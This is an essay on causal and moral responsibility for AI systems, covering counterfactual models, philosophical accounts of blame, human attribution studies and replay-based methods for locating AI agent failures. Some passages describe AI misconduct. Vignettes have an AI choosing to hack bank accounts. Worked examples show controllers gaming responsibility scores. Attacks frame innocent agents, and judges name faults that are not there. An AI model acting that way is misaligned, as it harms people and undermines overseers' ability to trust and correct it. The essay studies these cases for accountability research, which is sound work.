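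Their Gumbel-max model meets the condition. It scores each outcome by adding the logarithm of its probability to a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell-shaped curve. The outcome with the highest score occurs. To find the counterfactual, we keep random numbers that fit what happened and replace the original probabilities with the counterfactual ones. In this example, the model gives a 77 per cent chance that the streets would have flooded anyway and a 23 per cent chance that the town would have stayed dry.

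The probability that the release was necessary for the flooded streets is 1 in the first two simulators and 0.23 in the third, though all three fit the same records. Oberst and Sontag say that data cannot test the assumptions that distinguish such simulators. An investigator can sometimes avoid the problem by measuring the chance factors directly. If rain gauges and flow meters show how much water arrived that night, she does not have to infer it from the state of the streets.

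### When other agents react

Other agents are harder to hold fixed than luck, because they respond to what they see. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study several agents acting in turn under uncertainty, each with only partial information. They use the Gumbel-max model to hold luck fixed, then ask which decisions caused the outcome.

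In one example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in a victim's water or in his wine. He chooses the water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the poison had stayed in the wine and the antidote had been there too. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the result.

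The plain but-for test has trouble with a different case, in which an assassin has two chances to poison the water and takes the first, but would have taken the second if he hadn't. To save the victim, we have to change what the assassin does both times, so under this test the cause is a strange pair of facts, that he poisoned the water the first time and that he did not poison it the second.

Triantafyllou and colleagues start from the smallest set of decisions that would have to change, then check what each agent would have known in the changed history. A decision is part of the cause if the agent's information would have been the same, and only a background condition if it would have been different. By this test, the bodyguard is not a cause in the first example, and the first poisoning is the cause in the second example.

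Their method also closes a loophole in scoring. Suppose the dam's controller opens the gate at nine, and would have opened it at ten if it had still been shut. Under the version of the degree of responsibility they start from, this controller scores 1/2, while one that would have left the gate shut at ten scores 1. A controller could therefore halve its score by being more disposed to flood the town. Under their replacement, both controllers score 1.

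Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on simulated rounds of Goofspiel, a card game. In games with 12 actions, Halpern's definition included at least two actions that failed their information check in most rounds, and the but-for test included at least three. Correcting for this and for cases like the bodyguard's changed the agents' responsibility scores by up to 50 to 112 per cent in total, depending on the scoring method. These figures assume that the investigator has complete knowledge of the model and the chance events. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that the choice of model can considerably affect the causal claims.

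Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, average over chance outcomes instead of holding them fixed. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. Braking would have failed to stop the first car with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Either car could have prevented the crash by stopping. Mu and Najib compute each car's Shapley share of responsibility, assuming that any car whose behaviour isn't held fixed does its best to avoid a crash. The first car gets 0.64 and the second 0.24. They assign the remaining 0.12 to neither car, because it is the chance that both would have slid into the junction even if both had braked.

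We can get the same shares by sorting the possible states of the road:

| If they had braked | Probability | Who could have prevented the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Both cars would have stopped | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | Either car |
| Only the first would have stopped | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | The first car |
| Only the second would have stopped | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | The second car |
| Neither would have stopped | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | Nobody |

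The first car's share is 0.48 + 0.32/2 = 0.64, and the second's is 0.08 + 0.32/2 = 0.24. The car with the better grip gets the larger share because it had more power to prevent the crash. When the dam's controller acts alone, the same method assigns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 to the release and the unavoidable 0.2 to nobody.

The shares describe the cars' decisions, so they would be the same whatever the ice was like that day. An investigator who tests the road afterwards may be able to refine them. If she finds that the second car could not have stopped, only the second and fourth rows of the table remain possible. The second car's share then falls from 0.24 to 0, and the first car's rises to 0.48/0.60, or 0.8.

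## What besides causation makes an AI system responsible?

Three hypothetical dams each have a controller that opens a gate and floods the town below. The first controller releases 1.0 m of water under a clear sky, and an hour later an unforecast storm adds another 1.5 m. The second relies on a river gauge stuck at 3.0 m, so it calculates that the release will bring the river to 4.0 m, but the river is already at 4.5 m. The third could have kept the town dry only by sending the water into an occupied campsite. All three releases pass the but-for test, since each town would have stayed dry if the gate had stayed shut.

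A human operator would have a good excuse in each case. Without a forecast or a working gauge, she could not have known what the release would do. In the campsite case, she knew what it would do but had no better option. Beckers (2023) gives an example of the first excuse in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*. If a hotel guest turns on the light and a short-circuit follows, the guest caused it but is not responsible for it.

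In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) hold that someone is morally responsible for an outcome if and only if three conditions are met: her conduct came from an autonomous choice, her conduct was a causal factor in the outcome, and she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. The operator beside the campsite is excused because the other option was not a reasonable one. To keep their analysis simple, Braham and van Hees assume that everyone knows the consequences of every combination of choices and is uncertain only about what the others will choose.

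### Could it have done otherwise?

Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility requires an alternative. In a case based on Harry Frankfurt's 1969 work, Jones poisons Smith. Unknown to Jones, a man called Black also wants Smith dead, and would have got Jones to shoot Smith if Jones hadn't poisoned him. Jones could not have prevented the death, yet he seems responsible for it.

Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, defends the requirement that a person is morally responsible for what she has done only if she could have acted otherwise on some occasion, not necessarily at the moment of the act. For example, an operator who at nine o'clock can only choose which of two places to flood may have had a safe option at dawn, when a slow release of water would have made room in the reservoir.

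In formal accounts, the alternative usually depends on what the agent believed. Jones, for example, believed that Smith would live if the poison were put away. On Beckers's general scheme, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and it believed that some other action would have let it avoid being responsible. As it stands, this is circular because it defines responsibility in terms of responsibility. The accounts below differ mainly in how they remove the circularity.

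### Three accounts of one flood

In the overdetermined flood, the storm and the release each add 2.5 m. Before opening the gate, the controller estimated the probability of the storm at 0.9.

Beckers translates Braham and van Hees's conditions into causal models to compare them with his own and with those in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). That paper defines blameworthiness and intention but not responsibility, so the table gives Beckers's reconstruction of their view.

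| Account | What makes the action a cause | What the agent must have believed |
|---|---|---|
| Braham and van Hees | It was a necessary element of a sufficient set (Wright's test) | Another action was less likely to cause the outcome |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | It meets Halpern's 2015 definition, alone or as part of a cause | Another action made the outcome less likely |
| Beckers | It meets Wright's test, extended along chains, with a counterfactual condition added | Another action made the outcome less likely, or left it equally likely but was less likely to cause it |

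Braham and van Hees use game theory, so the storm must be modeled as an extra player. If the controller opens the gate, the release is certain to be a cause of the flood, because 2.5 m is enough by itself. If it keeps the gate shut, only the storm can cause a flood. The controller is therefore responsible, because it could have lowered its probability of causing the flood from 1 to 0 by keeping the gate shut.

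Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the probabilities of the flood itself, and then allow for the cost of the alternative:

blameworthiness = max(0, P(flood if open) − P(flood if shut)) × [N − max(0, cost of shut − cost of open)] / N

N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the costs count. If there are several alternatives, the score is the highest result among them. At the dam, the probability of a flood is 1 with the gate open and 0.9 with it shut, so blameworthiness is 0.1 before costs. If keeping the gate shut would have strained the wall at a cost of 4, and N is 10, blameworthiness falls to 0.06. The cost term handles cases like Bob's, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Few people would blame Bob, even though Tom's death depended entirely on his choice.

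Beckers also holds the controller responsible. He defines the degree of responsibility as how much the best alternative would have reduced the probability of the flood, plus α times how much it would have reduced the probability that the controller caused it. The weight α expresses how much causing the flood matters in itself. Here the degree is 0.1 + α.

The accounts come apart as the controller becomes more certain of the storm:

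| Probability the controller gave the storm | Braham and van Hees | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, ignoring cost | Beckers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Responsible | 0.8 | 0.8 + α |
| 0.9 | Responsible | 0.1 | 0.1 + α |
| 1 | Responsible | 0 | α |

When the controller is certain that the storm will flood the town anyway, its blameworthiness is zero. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept such results. If the army is certain to install a candidate whatever the voters do, they see no reason to blame someone who voted for him, though they add that nobody can be certain of this. Beckers finds such results unacceptable. If each member of a ten-person firing squad is sure that the others will shoot, none of them is blameworthy, so nobody is responsible for the death. On his view, someone who causes an outcome is responsible for it if she could have avoided being a cause without making the outcome more likely.

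The firing squad is a more persuasive example than the dam, because the victim would have lived if all ten had behaved well, while the storm would have flooded the town whatever anyone did. The controller might also have had a good reason to open the gate, such as relieving pressure on the wall. Beckers leaves costs out of his definition because he regards responsibility as weaker than blame and thinks costs matter only to blame. So his verdict on the controller who was certain may be less harsh than it sounds.

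Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recognise that a version of the problem arises in groups. In their example, each fisherman is justifiably confident that the others will overfish, so his restraint would save nothing and his blameworthiness is low. The group, treated as a single agent, could have saved the fish, so its blameworthiness is close to 1. They suggest dividing the group's score using Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, but leave the details to further research. Several AI controllers on one river, each expecting the others to open their gates, would raise the same difficulty.

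### Causing a flood and making one likelier

A choice that makes a flood less likely usually also makes the controller less likely to cause it. Beckers uses a bomb with two switches to construct a case where the two conflict, and the same structure can arise at a dam. If a storm comes, a tributary will flood the town whatever the controller does. If the gate is shut during the storm, the reservoir will also overflow, which would be enough to flood the town by itself. If the gate is open, a channel that operates only in storms will carry the released water safely past the town. Without a storm, the channel stays closed, so an open gate will flood the town. The controller estimates the probability of a storm at 0.6.

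| | Storm (0.6) | No storm (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate open | Flood from the tributary | Flood from the release |
| Gate shut | Flood from the tributary and the overflow | Dry |

Opening the gate raises the probability of a flood from 0.6 to 1. But it lowers the probability that the controller *causes* one from 0.6 to 0.4, because with the gate shut it would have caused any overflow. A controller built to minimise its chance of causing a flood would therefore open the gate and guarantee one. If no storm then came, the controller would surely be responsible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness and Beckers's degree of responsibility are both 0.4, but under a condition based only on the probability of causing the flood, the controller would not be responsible. Beckers concludes that the probability of the outcome should come first, and the probability of causing it should only break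 ties. An engineer who instructs a system not to cause harm has reason to rank the two probabilities the same way.

The objection to Braham and van Hees works only if the model includes the separate routes the water takes. In their own framework, outcomes follow directly from the players' choices, and the rule here would be that the town floods if the storm comes or the gate opens. Under that rule, opening the gate is certain to be a cause of the flood and keeping it shut is certain not to be, so the controller is responsible after all.

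Leaving out the routes also brings back the problem of preemption. If the first dam's release floods the town at noon and a second dam's water arrives at six, both controllers count as causes. Extending Wright's test along causal chains isn't enough to fix this. If the first gate had stayed shut and the second dam's water had flooded the town at six, the extended test would count keeping the first gate shut as a cause, because it left the streets dry for the later water to flood. Beckers therefore also requires that some alternative action would not have caused the outcome along the same route or part of it. Opening the gate would have caused the flood along part of that route, so keeping it shut is not a cause.

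Beckers also objects to Halpern's 2015 definition of causation, using an example from Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader orders his gang to join him in shooting someone, and any one bullet would have been enough to kill. Under Halpern's definition, only the leader caused the death. The others fire because he does, so the death depends on him alone. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result morally intolerable. If one controller opened its gate and signalled a second to do the same, and either release could flood the town on its own, Halpern's definition would not count the second controller's command as a cause of the flood. Beckers's definition counts both controllers' commands as causes.

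Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also treat intention as part of moral responsibility. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action been unable to affect that outcome. A controller that opens the gate to relieve pressure on the wall would have done so even if the town had stood on a hill, so it doesn't intend the flood, though it may still be blameworthy. They also require the agent to have had at least two possible actions. This requirement excludes Davidson's climber, who on their view had no choice left when his grip loosened, and it would also exclude a command caused by a flipped bit.

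### What did the controller believe?

All these calculations need the agent's probabilities, and an AI system may not have any in an obvious form. At best, the controller has a forecasting component that logs "storm: 0.9" before the controller chooses a command. The investigator can then replay the decision with a different number to see whether the command depended on it. But a network trained by trial and error may turn gauge readings into commands without calculating a probability. A language model can state a probability when asked, but that statement is another output and may not reflect what produced the command.

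Another method is to infer the belief from the behaviour. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024) build this inference into a simulated passenger in a partly self-driving car. Only the AI has information about which roads are congested. When the AI turns left, the passenger works out how likely she would have been to turn left under each possible state of the traffic, and updates her beliefs about the traffic.

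This works because the passenger knows that the AI is trying to reach her workplace. At the dam, a gate left open as a storm approaches could mean that the controller predicted the storm would miss, or that it gave no weight to the town. Responsibility depends heavily on which explanation is true, but a single command is again too little evidence to decide between them.

For a program, then, "belief" is best understood as information that affects its choice of command. An investigator can often establish that a program had such a belief, but can seldom put a precise number on it. That is enough to apply Beckers's yes-or-no condition in a clear case, such as a controller with a working gauge and an explicit flood warning, but not to distinguish a blameworthiness of 0.1 from 0.2.

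### What it ought to have known

Judging agents by their actual beliefs rewards ignorance. A controller that never receives a forecast has no reason to think that opening the gate makes a flood more likely, and its owner could deliberately withhold forecasts. People also have an incentive to stay ignorant. In such cases, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would calculate blameworthiness from the probabilities the person should have had. Their examples are a driver who has had several beers and believes that he is unlikely to cause an accident, and a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warning about patients with heart conditions. Their formula accepts any probabilities, so it needs no change.

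Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, apply this idea to systems that decide alone when they are confident and refer the other cases to a person. They judge the system by the level of knowledge a responsible AI system should have. For a wrong decision, they compare what happened with what the person would have decided without the system:

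| What went wrong | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| The operator alone would have avoided it | The system and whoever designed its rule for asking |
| The operator alone would have made the same mistake, and the system asked her | The operator |
| The operator alone would have made the same mistake, and the system didn't ask | The system and whoever designed its rule for asking |

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that asking for help would have changed nothing in the last row, but they still hold the system responsible because it should always consider that a person might help. That makes sense as a standard of conduct, but it no longer requires that the failure caused the outcome. The table also seems to assign some operators too little responsibility. If the system asks for help and recommends opening the gate, and the operator follows the advice although she would have decided against it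 on her own, the mistake falls in the first row and she bears no responsibility.

It is also unclear who is at fault when a program lacks knowledge it should have had. The doctor could have read the warning, but a controller with one stuck gauge had no way to install a second, so its builders seem to be the ones who should have known better. The answer may differ for a system that can look things up. When Everitt and colleagues gave language models a way to measure some blocks, the models often took too few measurements. If a language model running the dam could have checked a second gauge and didn't, its lack of knowledge resulted at least partly from its own behaviour.

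### How people judge

Psychologists have tested Hart and Honoré's claim that people prefer to trace an outcome to a voluntary act. *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains* (McClure, Hilton and Sutton, 2007) reports four experiments with chains of events that ended badly, for example in a forest fire. Participants judged voluntary actions to be better explanations than physical causes. Their beliefs about how far society could control each kind of cause accounted for this preference. How much each cause raised the probability of the outcome generally did not predict it.

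*Selecting explanations from causal chains* (Hilton, McClure and Sutton, 2010) reports two more experiments. In a chain of purely physical events, people tended to pick the most recent cause, but if the chain began with a human action, they traced the outcome back through the recent cause to that action. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) summarises a refinement that Lagnado and Channon reported in 2008. People rated actions as more causal and more blameworthy when they were intentional and foreseeable than when they were unintentional, and also rated them above physical events. By this pattern, people would blame an operator's deliberate release more than the storm, even if the storm came later and brought more water.

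An AI system fits neither category neatly. Tsirtsis and colleagues showed 50 participants 16 simulated commutes in which a human and an AI shared the driving and arrived late. Partway through, the AI prompted the human to choose who would drive the rest of the way. The human had information about road closures, and the AI had information about congestion. The commutes came in pairs that were identical except for the traffic on a road nobody took. In one commute of each pair, they would have arrived on time if the human had made the other choice.

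Participants held the human more responsible when the other choice would have worked, by an average of 6.5 points out of 100, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.75 to 13.8, so the effect might be zero. Across all the trials, they held the human more responsible than the AI. A model based on how expected the alternative was and whether it would have succeeded matched the average judgements of the human well, with a correlation of 0.83. For the AI, the best predictor was how long it had been driving, with a correlation of 0.96, although judgements of the AI varied little between trials. Individual participants differed widely. The time the human spent driving was the best predictor of 21 participants' judgements of the human, and the full model was the best predictor for only 3.

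Carro and Lagnado ran five studies with British and American participants, using stories in which somebody loses money because an AI system or its user hacks bank accounts. In the first, 50 people read about a user who asks an AI to make money, and the AI decides to do it by hacking. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42. The next two studies, with about 160 people each, varied who decided what and then swapped the roles:

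| Who decided, and who did the hacking | Causal rating of the user | Causal rating of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack | 82 | 62 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| The AI told the user to hack | 84 | 56 |
| The AI asked for money, and the user chose to hack | 93 | 27 |

Participants rated the human as more causal than the AI, whether the human ordered the hacking and the AI did it or the roles were reversed. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI under instructions as less free to refuse. But more autonomy didn't always raise the AI's rating, which was about the same whether the AI chose only the method or also the goal.

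A fourth study, with about 160 people, added the AI's developer, who had skipped the safety tests or ignored their results. Participants gave the developer a large causal role. This lowered their ratings of the user, especially when the user had asked only for money, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. A fifth study of similar size described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's rating fell from 51 to 25 when the user had made only the innocent request.

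### Causes, or people to hold to account?

That last result doesn't seem to reflect a judgement about causation alone. The user made the same request in both versions, and the money would have been equally safe without it. Part of the drop may come from comparing separate groups, since participants in the fifth study were older on average. But causal ratings also failed to match counterfactual judgements within a single group. When the user told the AI to hack, participants thought the loss would have been about equally unlikely if either one had been absent (24 and 22 out of 100), yet they rated the user as much more of a cause than the AI.

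McClure and colleagues' finding about social control suggests that people may also favor causes they can control. A town can regulate a dam but not a storm, so naming the release as *the* cause draws attention to something people can change. This is a sensible way to choose between causes and may help predict whom a jury will hold responsible, but it is poor evidence of how high the river would have been with the gate shut.

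The preference may still reflect a real difference between intentional actions and physical events. In the second experiment by Hilton and colleagues, people's choices followed how sufficient they thought a cause was for the outcome more closely than how much the outcome varied with it. An intentional action may well be more sufficient than a physical event, because a person who wants to burn down a forest will strike another match if the first goes out, while nothing makes lightning strike again if it fails to start a fire. An AI system that pursues a goal and works around obstacles would resemble the arsonist in this respect, regardless of what it understands. The bank stories don't test this directly and don't involve dams or storms, so we can only guess how people would divide responsibility for a flood between a controller and the weather.

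### Can a program be responsible at all?

A common view, also found in modern law, is that only humans and organisations can be responsible. On this view, the conditions above don't apply to a controller. Braham and van Hees's account points in the same direction, since their agents can reflect on their beliefs and desires and control what they do in response to reasons. Braham and van Hees take holding people accountable to mean making them liable to praise, blame or punishment. Engineers can retrain a controller or switch it off, but this resembles repairing or switching off a faulty pump, which people don't regard as punishment.

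Beckers replies by setting a weaker requirement for responsibility. He holds that current AI systems control any action that results from the correct operation of their program, which requires only minimal agency. Responsibility in his sense comes before blame and doesn't imply it. He wants a definition that a system can use to choose its actions, for example by avoiding responsibility for harm. A defender of the stricter view can accept all of this and still argue that the definition gives designers a useful rule for building controllers without showing that a controller can answer for what it does.

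Organisations make the strict view harder to defend, because a company has no mind of its own either. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that a group can be responsible for an outcome even when none of its members is. If so, responsibility doesn't always have to belong to a particular human being, and it is less obvious why a program could never have it. One answer is that a company contains people who can understand a complaint and change its policy, and it has money to pay the victims. A program could meet both conditions if it could respond to criticism and the law let it hold assets, but current controllers don't meet them. Braham and van Hees also think Pettit reaches his conclusion too quickly, even for groups.

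Pettit also warned that if a group is held responsible but none of its members are, the members could arrange things to escape blame, much as a careless owner might blame a program. The strict view also carries a risk, called the responsibility gap. If a system is autonomous enough, its owner and developer may have neither known what it would do nor been able to stop it, so nobody would meet the conditions for responsibility. Carro and Lagnado's participants left no such gap, since they gave the developer a large causal role even when the AI had chosen to hack. But that developer had neglected safety tests, so the study doesn't show how people would judge a careful one.

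Responsibility that comes with a role, like an employer's for employees, could cover that case. Beckers's example is a captain, who is responsible for everything that happens on the ship. A town could hold the dam's owner responsible for every release, including the one under a clear sky that nobody could have known was dangerous. The owner would have to pay even if she and the controller both had a perfect excuse. Some people will think this unfair to her, but otherwise the townspeople, who had no say over the gate, would bear the cost.

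## How well do the tests work on records of real AI systems?

Holding a dam's owner liable for every release settles who pays, but an investigator must still work out what a particular release caused. The same storm can't be repeated without the release, so the investigator has to calculate how high the river would have been without it. Testing an AI agent's action is easier if a computer kept a full record of the agent's work. An investigator can then restore the state just before the action, change the action, let the agent continue, and see whether the outcome recurs.

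Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, ran a counterfactual test in a simulated back office for an online shop, where an AI agent issues refunds, sends e-mails and adjusts stock. In one failed run of 44 steps, the agent paid a customer compensation for late deliveries, but its e-mail to him failed the final check. Canale and Soulis restored the state before the e-mail, at step 43, and replaced the e-mail with one written by another model. The agent then completed the task in all five runs.

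Some of those runs might have succeeded anyway, because the agent's behaviour is partly random, so Canale and Soulis also replayed the original e-mail five times from the same point as a placebo. One of those runs succeeded, so the measured effect of the correction was 80 percentage points, not 100. Another model had proposed changing a refund at step 42, but no run succeeded with that change, while three out of five succeeded with the original refund.

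The placebo, which restarts the agent at a random step with its own original action, matters because it led to success 27.7 per cent of the time across 62 failures. Of 13 recent models tested at proposing corrections, Grok 4.7 did best, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, though none of the differences between models was statistically significant. For five failures, no model proposed a correction that led to success.

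As in the dam example, the result depends on what replaces the action. Canale and Soulis use the best correction a model can generate. If that correction prevents the failure, the failure was still avoidable at that step. Several steps in the same run can pass this test, and the easiest one to repair may not be where the run first went wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) draws a fresh action from the same agent and measures how the chances of each outcome change. With this baseline, a bad decision that the agent makes every time seems to have no effect, because the fresh action is just as bad. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a method for investigating accidents that involve several AI agents, removes the command altogether.

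### What an exact replay needs

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, checked whether saved states replay exactly. In their environment, software tools sometimes failed at random, and a fixed program chose the actions so that no language model could add variation. They saved 24 states and restored five identical copies of each, all with the same random seed. The five copies agreed in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

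The saved states left out how far the original run had got through its sequence of random numbers, so the copies had different tool failures. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, all 24 copies matched the original.

The random tool failures correspond to the storm here, so a replay with different failures is like comparing tonight's release with a night that had a different storm. The copies' agreement with one another didn't reveal the mistake, because they all shared it. Checking the final result wouldn't have revealed it either, because the program kept retrying failed tools and reached the same result every time.

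Programs that do ordinary work are harder to reproduce. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) re-executed the recorded commands of coding agents and compared the output after every step. They could reproduce 70 of 94 runs, and the other 24 printed values that changed each time.

Replaying a language model exactly requires additional controls. Du and Chen fix the model's weights, the random seeds and the software versions. They also run one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server, because handling several requests together changes the order of additions and hence the rounding. A company that rents a model over the internet usually controls few of these conditions. It can still run many replays and estimate how often the outcome occurs with and without the action. But as with the sixty floods in a hundred storms, those figures may not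 show whether the action made the difference on one night. If the provider has since replaced the model, the replays test a different agent.

### Asking a model to read the log

Giving the log to a language model and asking it what went wrong uses far fewer resources. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Who&When, a collection of annotated failure logs from 127 multi-agent AI systems. The best method found the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the decisive step in 14.2 per cent, while some methods did worse than random guessing.

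Those results are from the spring of 2025. Du and Chen later ran three versions of the test with Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, which found the agent in 41 to 51 per cent of cases and the step in 26 to 34 per cent. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report that later methods have raised scores on Who&When, but that researchers disagree about how much of the gain is real.

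There are good reasons to distrust benchmarks of this kind. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on the data they examined. The same rule did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step a replay could confirm, but such failures were rare. In their own collection of 596 failed customer-service runs, only 66 contained an action that put the goal out of reach. In the rest, the agent stopped too early, and the label marks where it stopped. Planted errors can also leave clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a set of runs in which the agent's reasoning always ended at the planted mistake, so picking the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7 per cent of the time.

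Shen and colleagues used replays to check whether four language-model judges, including GPT-6 Astra, could identify the decisive step in a coding agent's failed runs. They restarted the agent from many points in each of 47 runs and estimated its chance of success from each point. A step that takes the chance from 0.6 to 0.1, for example, lowers it by 0.5. They called the step with the largest drop decisive. Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named that step. The agent's chance of success didn't fall at 66 per cent of the steps the judges named.

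A human annotator did not do obviously better. The researchers used replay to test ten of the steps the annotator had marked, and five showed no drop. If annotations are this unreliable as a guide to causes, a score on Who&When mostly measures agreement with the annotators, and a judge with a low score may occasionally have been right.

Using replay instead takes a lot of computation, though. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations for each failed run. They could also use only the 21 of 150 tasks that the agent sometimes completed and sometimes failed. If an agent always fails a task, its chance of success is zero from the start, so this method can't identify a step that lowered it.

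### How Audita traces a command

Audita starts with better records. Every machine, program and human supervisor sends signed messages. Each message lists the earlier messages it responds to and the change in the world that it is meant to produce, and a cryptographic seal makes later tampering detectable. After an accident, the investigator defines the outcome precisely, for example as a robot coming within half a metre of a person. The analysis then has three stages:

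1. **Did the effect arrive?** A command remains a candidate only if its intended effect occurred and an unbroken chain connects it to the outcome. The dam controller's command on the night the valve stuck would drop out here, and so would a dangerous command that a supervisor cancelled in time.
2. **How much did it matter?** Audita applies Halpern's 2015 definition of actual cause to the remaining commands and gives each participant a degree of responsibility. A required action that nobody took, such as an emergency stop, can also be a cause.
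3. **Does a replay confirm it?** The program removes each proposed cause and runs the events again. It reports the cause only if the risk of the accident falls by at least a set amount.

Audita then checks separately whether each participant broke a rule that applied to it. It can therefore report that a participant caused an accident without being at fault, or broke a rule without causing one.

Du and Chen tested the method on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems. Three models each proposed an answer, a fourth combined the answers, and others planned and checked the work. They planted faults and measured the total difference between each method's responsibility scores and the true scores. Du and Chen also tested the methods on simulated robot accidents.

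| Method | Error on live failures | Average error on simulated accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 | Not reported |
| Audita, with the correct answers | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Audita without the rules about duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Language-model judge | 0.589 | 0.303 to 0.343 |

The comparison puts the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, at a disadvantage because it could name only one component responsible for each failure. In 95 to 98 per cent of the live failures, one of the solvers and the model combining the answers were jointly responsible, so no judge with that limit could have given the correct answer.

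The fifth row of the table shows Audita without its rules about duties. This version did no better on the live failures than methods that change one step at a time, such as the one *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses to repair failed runs. On the simulated accidents it did slightly worse than the judges. Much of Audita's advantage therefore comes from its rules about who was supposed to do what. Those rules are useful for assigning fault, but the results don't show that Audita's causal test alone is more accurate. The Shapley value also had a lower error than the full method (0.041 against 0.111) when the teams used the smallest of three models.

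### Accidents with no culprit

CulpaBench, Du and Chen's collection of simulated accidents, includes 300 in which something in the surroundings caused the harm and no participant contributed. Audita identified no participant as responsible in any of them. The language-model judges named a participant in every run, in all three versions of the test, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. A program that looks for the most unusual message also named a participant every time, because it can always find a message that is more unusual than the rest.

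This may be the most worrying result about judges for separating an AI system's effects from natural ones, because a judge that behaved the same way at the dam would attribute the effects of every storm to the controller or the operator.

Audita's perfect score means less than it seems to, however, because no participant's message in these 300 cases had any path to the accident, so the first stage left nothing to grade. A harder case would have a controller sending commands while a storm flooded the town by itself. In another group of CulpaBench accidents, which comes closer to this, two commands look equally dangerous in the transcript, but a lock stopped one from having any effect. Audita identified the real cause every time because its records include what physically happened as well as what everyone sent.

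Newer judges may also tend to find fault. Shen and colleagues mixed ten successful runs in with the failures without telling the judges. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each reported a mistake in eight of the ten, compared with four for GPT-5.5 and three for the older o3. Two annotators, a human and a model working from the same pages, reported only one mistake in total. Some of the judges' reports may have been fair, since an agent can make a mistake and recover.

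The task also seems to matter. Canale and Soulis had five models watch runs as they unfolded, without knowing how each would end, and allowed one intervention per run. The models intervened in only one to eight of 25 runs that were going to succeed. A model deciding whether to intervene may be more willing to leave a run alone than one that has to find an error. Neither experiment included an accident with a natural cause, such as a storm, so they don't show how these newer models would judge one.

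### What the scores leave out

Du and Chen calculated the true answers for CulpaBench using Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, the same measure that Audita calculates. They wrote a separate program for this, which let them find a bug that made Audita discard emergency stops even when the stop had contributed to the accident. But two programs that follow the same definition should agree whether or not the definition is right, so an error of 0.000 is not evidence for the definition itself.

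The scores also depend on which variables the model includes. Audita's causal model has variables for messages and for required actions that nobody took, but not for the weather. In the overdetermined flood, the storm still floods the town if we remove the release, and the model has no storm variable to remove along with it. As the method is defined, the release would apparently score 0. If a second dam's release took the storm's place, each release would score 1/2. These scores match von Wright's distinction between a stroke and a second gunman, but here the distinction results from what the record contains, not from an argument for it.

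The simulated accidents are based on 42 public reports of real accidents involving robots. None of those reports describes two causes that could each have produced the accident alone. When several things went wrong, all of them were necessary for the accident. Du and Chen took the cases with two sufficient causes from law and philosophy. Such overdetermination may therefore be rarer in practice than its prominence in the literature suggests, though 42 accidents is a small sample, and storms and dams may combine differently from the causes of robot accidents.

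Audita cannot detect influence that is not in the record. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination between agents outside the record, 0.157 of the responsibility was missing from the findings, but none of it was reassigned to an innocent participant. The controllers of two dams on one river can influence each other outside the record without exchanging messages, because each reads a water level that the other has changed.

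A participant can also make an innocent participant's action count as a cause. Suppose the second dam's controller opens its gate only when it sees the first controller's routine hourly report. Without the report, the town would not have flooded, so the report passes the but-for test and scores 1. Du and Chen simulated 600 attacks of this general kind, and the innocent participant's causal score rose to 1 every time. Audita identified the attacker and never found the innocent participant at fault, because that participant had broken no rule.

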